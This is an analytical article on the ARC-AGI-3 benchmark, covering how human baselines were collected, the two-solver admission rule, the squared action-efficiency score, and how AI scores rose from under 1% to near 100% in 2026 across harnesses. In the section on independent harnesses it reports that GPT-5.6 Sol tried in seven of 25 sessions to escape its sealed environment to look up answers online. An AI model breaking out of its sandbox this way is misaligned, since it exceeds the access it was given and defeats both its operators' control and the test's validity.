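The published totals don't quite agree. The technical report counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from the same month, counts 458. Excluded sessions might account for the difference. The report also gives 2,893 attempts at the 414 candidate games, which is about seven per game, not ten. That is also about six attempts per participant, although the report says participants got through roughly nine games in a session.

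One likely reason is that a play counted as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. The total therefore leaves out people who pressed a few keys and moved on, which makes solve rates higher. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, by contrast, any look longer than five seconds counted.

The foundation also excluded sessions from a small group who rushed through the games, often abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. It thought they had misunderstood the pay scheme, but they may have understood it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* had already pointed out that a fixed session with $5 per solution rewards people for leaving hard puzzles. Someone who played every ARC-AGI-3 game to the 30-minute cutoff would see three games and could earn at most $15 in bonuses. Removing the rushed sessions probably raised the solve rates too.

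The remaining participants had the same incentive, and the time data suggest that it affected them. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The median was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones, so at least half of the people who failed stopped long before anyone prompted them. They may have stopped because of the rate of pay, which makes their failures weaker evidence that they couldn't have finished the game.

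### What two solvers out of ten can show

Suppose a share *p* of people can finish a game, and ten people try it independently. The chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹, because any of the ten could be the one. In every other case at least two succeed, so the chance that the game passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹.

A game that only one person in ten can finish still has a 26% chance of passing. The chance rises to 62% if one in five can finish it, 85% if three in ten can, and 99% if half can. The rule therefore admits nearly all games that half of people can finish, along with many that most people can't.

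The effect on the benchmark depends on the games the studio submits. Suppose it tests 300 games: 100 that 10% of people can finish, 100 that 30% can, and 100 that 50% can. About 210 will pass, and fewer than half of those will be from the easiest group.

Extra testing makes the rule easier to pass. With a two-solver minimum, a game that one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance of passing with one panel of ten, and a 46% chance if it gets a second panel after failing with the first. The studio reworked games between tests, so they presumably became easier, but some of the improvement in their results would have been luck. At least ten people played each of the 25 public games, and 20 of the games had more than ten testers, usually 11 to 15. With 14 testers and the same minimum, a game that one person in ten can finish passes more than 40% of the time.

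ARC Prize's published results for the public games show that players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). Without lp85, a game with 54 plays and a low success rate, the figure is 45%.

| Share of players who finished the game | Number of public games |
|---|---|
| More than half | 6 |
| Exactly half | 4 |
| From a quarter to just under half | 11 |
| Less than a quarter | 4 |

All ten players finished r11l, the easiest of the 25 games. The measurements in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) show how much its opening picture reveals about how to play. A coloured disc lies halfway between two other objects, and a line connects it to each. An empty ring elsewhere on the screen is exactly the disc's size. These clues suggest that the disc belongs in the ring, and that moving the two objects will move the disc.

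At the other end, two people out of 14 finished bp35 and two out of 12 finished sp80. These panels are too small to estimate the games' difficulty precisely. Two successes in 14 are compatible with a true solve rate from 2% to 43% (95% confidence interval). It is also somewhat unclear which version the players saw, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the public games, including sp80 and r11l, on 14 April 2026.

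The 42% is probably higher than the solve rate for the benchmark as a whole. The designers chose easier games for the public set and describe the private ones as significantly more difficult. As with ARC-AGI-2, the published plays also seem to include the ones that qualified the games for admission, which would raise the figure further.

### Is that easy?

People who enjoy puzzles can easily overestimate how many others will solve them. After playing the three preview games, jyesawtellrickson wrote in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* that people could solve them without too much thinking. In the controlled study, six of 13 people finished ls20, four of ten finished ft09, and six of ten finished vc33, for a total of 16 of 33, or just under half.

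If "easy" means that most untrained people succeed, only the six games in the top row of the table clearly qualify. Yet the ARC Prize Foundation calls its two-solver minimum an "easy for humans" threshold, and its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that "Humans score 100%". That figure follows from the admission rule, which excluded any game that would have lowered it. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 called the contrast between this 100% and the models' scores of under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that was bound to give the result they wanted. From the charts in the technical report, momom2 estimated that people averaged between 40% and 80%.

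ARC Prize responds that it claims only that people can solve the games. In its post on the human study, it calls every game "100% solvable by humans" because at least two of about ten people, and typically five or more, finished it with no training. The public results support this, as 16 of the 25 games had at least five solvers.

The two-solver rule is very good evidence for that narrower claim. Nobody gets through six or more levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game by luck, as they might with a multiple-choice question. One complete run therefore proves that a person can learn the game from scratch, and a second makes it less likely that the first player was exceptional or had seen something similar. The think-aloud study by Liu and colleagues supports the claim independently. Its players had up to an hour per game, and at least one of them completed each of the 25 public games. They were somewhat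 selected, though, because everyone had to finish a practice game first.

LeGris and colleagues, who studied how people solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, would call this competence, meaning that somebody can do the task. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a machine lacks an ability that some people have, but it can't show that the machine does worse than the typical person. A reader who sees "Humans score 100%" next to a model's score will probably read it as a comparison with the typical person.

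The 42% also understates people's ability because it counts only completed games. A player who gets stuck on the last level scores the same as one who never finishes the first. Five of the public games had ten players each, with every player's progress published. Those players finished the game in 28 of 50 plays (56%) but completed 243 of the 340 levels across those plays (71%).

The difference is especially large for bp35, which has nine levels. Only two of its 14 players finished, but four others reached the last level and at least ten completed six levels or more, so most had clearly understood the game. By contrast, at least seven of sp80's 12 players completed no more than two of its six levels, so games with the same number of solvers can be difficult in very different ways.

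### A rule that would secure a majority

The studio could not ensure that most people can finish a game by requiring at least six out of ten testers to finish it. A game that exactly half of people can finish would still pass 38% of the time. Requiring nine out of ten would cut this to 1%, but it would also reject most of the good games. A game that 80% of people can finish would pass only 38% of the time.

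The studio would therefore need more testers. One sensible target is to admit a game no more than 5% of the time if half of people can finish it, and at least 80% of the time if 70% can. The smallest panel that meets both conditions has 37 people, at least 24 of whom must finish the game.

| Rule | Chance of passing if 30% of people can finish | If 50% can | If 70% can | If 80% can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
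| 2 of 10 | 85% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 6 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 85% | 97% |
| 9 of 10 | under 1% | 1% | 15% | 38% |
| 15 of 20 | under 1% | 2% | 42% | 80% |
| 24 of 37 | under 1% | 5% | 81% | 99% |

A panel of 20 testers, at least 15 of whom must finish the game, is enough if the studio wants to keep only games that about 80% of people can finish. The studio needs the larger panel if it also wants to keep most of the games that 70% can finish.

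The foundation could probably afford this. A session cost about $130 and covered about nine games, or roughly $14 a play before bonuses. A panel of 37 would cost about $530 per game, compared with about $145 for ten people. With three candidates tested for every one kept, the larger panel would add roughly $1,200 to the cost of each game in the benchmark. During the preview, the foundation told donors that $5,000 would fund the creation of one game. It could reduce the added cost by dropping a candidate after its fourteenth failure, because the candidate could no longer reach 24 successes.

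Losing games would be a bigger problem. The rule requires 65% of testers to finish a game, and only four of the 25 public games (r11l, cd82, tu93 and sc25) reached that share. At that rate, about 22 of all 135 games would remain, probably fewer because the private games are harder. The studio, which already struggled to find ideas, would need several times as many.

Shortening games would save some of them. If bp35 ended after its sixth level, it would still meet the six-level minimum, and at least ten of its 14 players (71%) would have finished it. Ending ar25 after the sixth of its eight levels would raise its solve rate from 50% to 80%. But the later levels require players to combine everything they have learned, and they carry the most weight in the benchmark's score.

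## Scoring AI against human action counts

A player that tries enough actions can finish many levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game without understanding it, as the systematic search program did in the preview. If the benchmark counted only wins, that program would have looked better than the contest's language models. The foundation therefore also counts actions and compares the total with the number people needed on the same level.

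An action is anything the player sends to the game, such as a key press or a click. Thinking and tool calls do not count as actions. According to *Tycho* (2026), a paper about an agent that writes its own simulation of each game, restarting a level counts as one action, and actions from the failed attempt stay in the total.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent player should save, and treats the action count as a measure of all four. This is fair for data and risk, because a player who takes fewer actions sees fewer game states and meets fewer hazards. It is much less convincing for time and computation, because a model can think for an hour between actions without lowering its score.

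The human counts come only from first plays. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* describes this as a way to measure learning instead of memory. The counts include all the actions people took to find out how the game works, so a player who already knows a game can easily beat the human count.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). If people needed *h* actions for a level and the AI finished it in *a* actions, the level score is

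min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

An unfinished level scores zero. The baseline *h* is the median count among the first-time players who completed that level. With an even number of players, it is the slower of the middle two. Squaring makes the score drop quickly as the AI uses more actions:

| AI's actions, compared with the baseline | Level score | Score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
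| 1.2 times | 69% | 83% |
| 1.5 times | 44% | 67% |
| 2 times | 25% | 50% |
| 3 times | 11% | 33% |
| 5 times | 4% | 20% |

The designers thought that half credit for twice the actions was too generous. ARC Prize (2026) dates the squaring to 9 March 2026 in the release notes for its software, along with a rule that gives later levels more weight. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because people and machines can sometimes pass the early levels by luck. The game score is the smaller of two numbers:

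- the weighted average of the level scores, with zeros for unfinished levels;
- the weights of the finished levels divided by the weights of all levels.

The total is the plain average of the game scores. The foundation adapted the method from a robot navigation measure, Success weighted by Path Length, which gives a robot less credit for reaching its goal by a roundabout route.

Suppose an AI finishes a game with five levels:

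| Level and weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | (*h*/*a*)² | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Total: 15 | 150 | 200 | | | 10.41 |

The weighted average is 10.41/15, or 69.4%. The AI finished every level, so the second number is 100% and doesn't affect the result. Slow play on the last level alone lowered the score by 25 points. If the AI had stopped before that level, it would still have scored 61.1%, so finishing the hardest level added only about eight points.

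The cap on the whole game matters when an AI plays the early levels very well and then gets stuck. An AI that scores 1.15 on each of the first four levels and 0 on the fifth would have a weighted average of 76.7%, but the cap lowers this to 10/15, or 66.7%. *Witness* (2026), which uses the same score for a different set of puzzles, explains that extra efficiency on one level can make up for slow play on another but never for an unsolved level.

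An AI can therefore score 100% without matching people on every level. If it earns 1.15 on the first four levels of the example, it can use nearly 20% more actions than people on the fifth and still score 100%. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as beating every level at or above the median human efficiency, which is slightly more than the formula guarantees.

In a November 2026 result, the agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* finished 143 of the 183 public levels (78%), and its median action count on those levels was 0.77 times the human baseline, but it scored only 59.4% under these rules. The levels it missed came at the ends of games, where the weights are largest, and it used more actions than people on about a third of the levels it finished. Its very low action counts on its best levels added little to its score, since 62% of the levels it finished had already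 reached the maximum.

### 115% or 132%?

The technical report is inconsistent about that maximum. Its text limits a level score to 115%, but its formula, min(1.15, *h*/*a*)², also squares the cap, which would allow 132%.

ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, limits the score for a level to "at most 1.15", or 115%. *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), two papers on game-playing agents, also describe the official scoring program as squaring before applying the cap. An AI therefore reaches the maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, whereas the printed formula would require 13% fewer. In the five-level example, the printed formula would give 74.0% instead of 69.4%.

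### The action budget

In official tests, the foundation stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. Testing one leading model on the whole benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and letting an AI continue past that limit would add little to its score. Finishing at exactly five times the baseline scores (1/5)², or 4%, on the level, and finishing later would score less. On the last level of the example, which has a third of the game's weight, the limit can lower the game score by at most 1.3 points. The report illustrates the formula with an AI that takes 100 actions to a human's 10 and scores 1%, but an official test would stop that AI at 50.

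The foundation calls the budget's overall effect negligible. That is true for the level where the AI runs out of actions, but the AI also can't play the levels after it. Suppose an AI needs six times the baseline number of actions to work out the first level of a five-level game and would then match people on the other four. It would score 93.5% without the budget and zero with it. This is an extreme case, since first levels are easy tutorials. But a slow start followed by good play is a plausible way to learn a game, and the squared formula is no reason to think that the budget barely lowers such a player's score.

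The model's instructions don't cover any of this. The official prompt presents the task as a game and winning as the goal, without mentioning the number of actions. The human testers had no financial reason to save actions either, because their bonus depended only on finishing.

### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest action count among about ten first-time players. The foundation left out the best player as a possible outlier, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An AI could score at most 100% on any level.

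On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median and raised the cap to 115%. It gave two reasons. In at least one level, players could not see the best route from the start, so an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach however well they played afterwards. Under the old cap, someone could also beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%.

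ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised both human and AI scores by half a percentage point. The leading models' scores stayed close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% at launch, as quoted in *Workspace Optimization*, to 0.50% in the revised technical report, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline cannot lower a score, so something else must have changed, perhaps the games or the test runs.

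A more capable player could gain much more than half a point. If the second-best person took 20 actions on a level and the median person took 30, an AI that took 40 would score 56% against the median person, up from 25% against the second-best.

The change makes no difference on levels that only two or three people completed, because the slower of two players and the middle one of three are both the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people finished the last level, which has the most weight, so the "median human" there is still the second-best player if the foundation drew the baselines from the plays it published.

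New versions of 15 public games came out on the same day, and *Workspace Optimization* found that their combined published baselines rose by 11.3%, from 9,215 to 10,253 actions. The new definition and changes to the games may each explain part of the increase, so scores from before and after 14 April are not directly comparable.

### What would a typical person score?

The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-3 is that of a hypothetical player who takes exactly the baseline number of actions on every level of every game. The baselines for different levels can come from different people, and they exclude everyone who failed to complete the level. Critics object that a typical tester, who often doesn't finish, would score far lower. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* earlier made a similar objection to the 100% figure for ARC-AGI-2.

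A person's score on a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels they completed, so ARC Prize's own results show how far below 100% the average human score must be. Ten people played ft09, which has six levels. Four finished and could have scored up to 100%. One completed three levels, for a maximum of 6/21, or 29%. Two completed two levels (14%), one completed one level (5%), and two completed none. Even if all ten had been as efficient as possible, they would have averaged 46%.

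The same calculation for all 25 public games gives an average maximum between 59% and 64%. It is a range because ARC Prize lists only the ten best plays of each game. The true average must be lower, because some people took more actions than the baseline on levels they completed. These figures rule out the upper part of the 40% to 80% range that momom2 estimated from charts, at least for the public games.

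*Tycho* instead ranks AI runs against 340 human plays of the public games, first by levels completed and then by actions used, and counts a tie as half a win. An agent with a RHAE of 38.1% beat 40% of the human plays of an average game, one with 43.9% beat 53%, and one with 50.2% beat 58%. A score in the low forties is therefore about the middle of the human range. A typical person might not score exactly that, because an AI can get the same total by playing some games perfectly and failing others. But an ordinary tester would probably score around half of what "100%" suggests.

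There is no published human average for the semi-private games, on which the foundation tests commercial models. It is also unclear whether people would do better or worse on them than on the public games. The technical report describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

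The designers reply, as they do about solve rates, that they claim only that people can solve the games. On that reading, a score of 100% is a target for machines, based on the action counts of people who succeeded. It poorly describes how people performed, and an AI that scores 60% has probably done better than most testers.

momom2 also complained that the score comes close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an AI matches the best human. This is too harsh, especially since the baseline is no longer the second-best player. The runs compared in *Tycho* are spread from 5.2% to 100%, with several between 40% and 80%. The squared formula does compress differences among weak players, though. An AI that takes four times as many actions as people gets 6% for a level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, which is hard to tell apart from failing.

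### Accuracy and cost

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 needed no such formula, because a solver gets only two tries at each answer and learns nothing from the puzzle between tries. The score is the share of correct answers, and ARC Prize reports the cost beside it. For example, Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 contest winner scored 24% at $0.20 a task. A RHAE of 24% is harder to interpret, because it could mean that an AI finished every level with about twice as many actions as a human, or that it played a few games very well and failed the rest. Publishing the number of completed levels beside the score would distinguish these cases.

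RHAE leaves out computation, so ARC Prize also reports cost for ARC-AGI-3, using retail prices. In one run on GPT-5.6, *Tycho*'s agent scored 100% on the public games at an estimated $179 a game, compared with roughly $14 for a human play. But a price cut can make a model look more efficient without changing how it plays or how many actions it takes.

Action counts can distinguish between runs that receive the same capped score. The same agent scored 100% with both GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but used 7,766 actions with GPT-5.6 and 6,641 with Claude Opus 5. Both runs took fewer than half the actions in the human baseline and reached the maximum score on more than 90% of the levels.

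## How ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100%, March to December 2026

ARC-AGI-3 stayed hard for AI for just over five months, compared with about five years for the first version and one year for the second. ARC Prize launched it on 25 March 2026, when no leading model scored above 0.5%, and in early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The same model scored only 62.7% in a different harness, the software that runs the model. People still dispute how much of the early failure was due to the models and how much to their harnesses.

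The table below covers the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and summarises older parts of the conversation when the conversation gets too long.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
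|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The dates come from ARC Prize. Faisal reports the Standard scores of the three newest models from ARC Prize's December results. Fable 5.2 presumably scored 97.7% with the Provider Adapter, since its Standard score was 81.2%.

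### The rules at launch

At launch, ARC Prize said that official scores would involve no harness. Every model got the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. But software still had to send each screen to the model and decide how much history to include, so this setup was also a harness, and by May ARC Prize was calling it one. The four launch runs cost between about $2,200 and $8,900 each.

The foundation wanted to test models as it had tested people, with no preparation for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* identifies two kinds of preparation that would make the comparison unfair: building a system around particular public games, and building one around games of this type in general, for example by training it on lookalikes. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. Harness builders can post their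 public scores on a separate community leaderboard.

The foundation's main evidence against harnesses was an experiment in which one harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 enormously on a variant of the game tr87 but not at all on bp35. The foundation concluded that trouble reading the screens or using the controls did not explain the model's low scores. It also concluded that a harness built around some games does not help with new ones.

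The first conclusion seems right, but the example is weak evidence for the second. The researchers had built their harnesses around ls20, ft09 and vc33, so tr87 was apparently also new to them, and the harness worked there. It failed on bp35, which is one of the hardest public games for people too.

### ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models on public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. The analysis found three common errors.

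The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to copy a picture in the corner. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen one key turn the container and another dip it. It never worked out how to use the two together to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, the game about matching a key to an exit, as if it were Breakout, and in other runs models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. They kept using actions on these ideas after they had failed. People make such comparisons too, but the player who saw a Mario pipe in bp35 gave up the idea once it didn't work.

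The third error was to win a level with a wrong theory of the game and then keep using it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports the character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking the targets, never recovered, and finished with a score of 2.04%.

The two models also failed differently. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on one theory, which was often wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect the game depends on, then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

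ARC Prize treated these failures as a weakness in the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.5 that is doubtful, because the harness may have been deleting its reasoning after every move, as OpenAI found in July with a later model. A model that has lost its record of rejecting an idea, such as Tetris, may well propose it again. The GPT-5.5 reasoning that ARC Prize studied also came from a separate "analysis mode", because ARC Prize's normal tests did not return any reasoning. The analysis is a good record of what went wrong in the games, but weaker evidence of the causes.

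### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games on 9 July, then the record. The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI looked through the model's attempts and published its explanation on 29 July as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

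OpenAI's models reason privately before each reply. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each move. It still had a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

The 175,000-character limit leaves room for at most 42 screens, since each screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. Judging by the human baselines, people needed about 56 actions on the average public level, and each action produces at least one new screen. A model that played as efficiently as a person would therefore no longer be able to see the start of an average level by the time it reached the end.

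OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. One, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It generated less reasoning before each action because it no longer had to redo its earlier reasoning.

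This gain is hard to attribute to coaching, because neither setting contains any information about the games. Restoring GPT-5.6 Sol's memory closed most of the gap with the average human tester, but its new score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for that tester on the same games.

### How ARC Prize changed its rules

François Chollet replied within days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and any that contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings if their makers had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He accepted that companies would then be tested under different settings, if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

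The new rule took effect between late July and early September. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from either the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter. This reversal is smaller than it may appear, because the launch report had predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had when OpenAI built it into o1. Retained reasoning and compaction were already part of those products by July.

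The Decoder's headline is less well supported than OpenAI's finding. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was on the public games, while the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on 24 July was on the semi-private ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games were apparently easier for it. If the same ratio held with the two settings on, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. However, the official comparison may have been unfair to OpenAI's model. The Decoder notes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested it through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

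### The same model in five harnesses

Meanwhile, independent developers were getting far higher scores on the public games with models that scored poorly in official tests. GPT-5.6 is the best example of the range of scores, because several groups ran it on the same 25 games.

| Harness | What it gives the model | GPT-5.6 score, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official, July | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
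| OpenAI's two settings | Its earlier reasoning and a summary of older play | 38.3% |
| Jeremy Berman's | A log file and a computer on which to write programs | 73.7% |
| Schema | A procedure for writing and testing each game's rules as a program | 95.35% |
| Tycho | A simulation of each game, written by the agent | 100% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, published in July. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action will change them, and checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far. When a prediction fails, it revises the program. Once the program works, the model can try out plans inside it, which saves moves because only actions in the real game count towards the score.

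Schema scored 98.98% with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. For both this score and the GPT-5.6 score, any game that scored below 80% on the first run was rerun with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and the better score counted. Human testers had one attempt at each game. Even so, an average of 98.98% over 25 games means that no game scored below about 74%. That includes bp35, on which Opus 4.6 had scored zero with the earlier harness. The improvement on bp35 came from the newer models, the better harness, or both.

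Jeremy Berman, a developer, used a much simpler setup. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he gave Claude Opus 5 Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. The instructions did not tell the model to write programs, but it wrote 269, totalling nearly 12,700 lines. It wrote code to read the screen for every game, code to search for good moves in 23 games, and a working simulator for nine. It scored 96.2% for $540, or about $22 a game, not far above the roughly $14 that the foundation paid for each human play. The cost was low because a program can plan and carry out many moves without calling the model each time.

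Berman then ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with the same setup. It used about three times as many actions as Opus 5, and in seven of 25 sessions it tried to get out of its sealed environment to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did. Replays of the public games are freely available, so a public score from a system with internet access would be weak evidence of its ability.

Spending more did not reliably lead to a better score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May entry that reached 63.1% for $4,788 and a July entry that reached 78.4% for $1,040. Good record-keeping seems to matter more. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that keeps the game's history in an external log and looks up only the parts it needs. In the research behind it, this approach used between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens that Schema and a similar harness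 used for comparable scores. A related method, which lets a model use code to search a complete record of its play, won the paper prize in ARC Prize's 2026 contest.

None of these results came from the semi-private games, and most of the harnesses gave the model a computer to write programs on, which the launch rules did not allow. The results show that models that failed the official tests could learn most of the public games with better support, but not how the same systems would have done on games their builders had never seen.

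### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
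| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

In the Standard harness, higher reasoning effort improved Astra's score and lowered its cost, because Astra finished games in fewer actions and each action requires another call to the model. With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses 167 times. In those cases, the adapter run used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times as fast.

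Most of the adapter's benefit at the setting that produced the 96.7% result probably came from keeping a better record of the game, because a model that does little or no private reasoning has little of it to preserve. ARC Prize would have to test retained reasoning and compaction separately to be sure.

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from the adapter, because a player who did so on 96% of all levels would score around 90% or more. The comparison is demanding because the median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it wrote equations for reflections.

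The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin objects that Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness, and adds that her own outlet had repeated the comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. But Constantin's headline gives the adapter too much credit. In OpenAI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same kind of memory as the adapter provides and scored only 38.3%, on games that were apparently easier, so the adapter could not have produced 99.9% without a much better model.

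### Hard games or missing memory?

OpenAI's strongest argument concerns the comparison with people. ARC Prize said that people and AI received identical information and the same prompt, with no advantage on either side. The instructions were the same, but human testers also remembered why they had made their last move, while the test removed GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning. The companies train their models to work with that reasoning available, and customers use them that way, so a test that removes it does not measure the product that customers are offered.

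However, the harness did allow models to remember. The official prompt told them that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have written down its plans, but it mostly didn't. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and newer models are better at it. Using the same harness for every model also makes it possible to compare companies, which different adapters would not allow.

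The scores suggest that both explanations were partly right. If missing memory had been the whole problem, scores in the Standard harness should have stayed low, but the best rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% by the end of the year. Some of that rise could reflect changes to the harness, since it is unclear whether the September version still dropped old messages as the July version did. But such a change would not easily explain the increase from Astra's 62.7% in September to Fable 5.2's 81.2% two months later. The games were probably not the whole problem either, since two general settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

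How much each explanation matters depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed most of the test with its memory restored. GPT-6 Astra lost 37 points without the adapter and almost none with it, so by September the best model's main difficulty with ARC-AGI-3 was playing without a proper memory. Finding out how much each explanation matters for the models tested at launch would require rerunning them on the semi-private games with their reasoning retained. Their scores of under 1% were accurate for that setup but probably understated what the models could do.

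The choice of harness also changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon is within three points of the leader with the adapter but 31 points behind in the Standard harness. With the adapter, the top scores on ARC-AGI-3 are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Scores in the Standard harness still separate them, though the differences may reflect how well the models take notes.

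### Practice on similar games

Better memory and reasoning may not explain the whole rise, because every model from Opus 5 onwards came out after the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, but notes there is no evidence that it used the actual games. ARC Prize attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning.

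Guanghan Ning, who runs the private puzzle-game benchmark Witness, found a smaller improvement on it. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, although it was well ahead of Fable-class models on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thought training on games of the same genre would produce this pattern.

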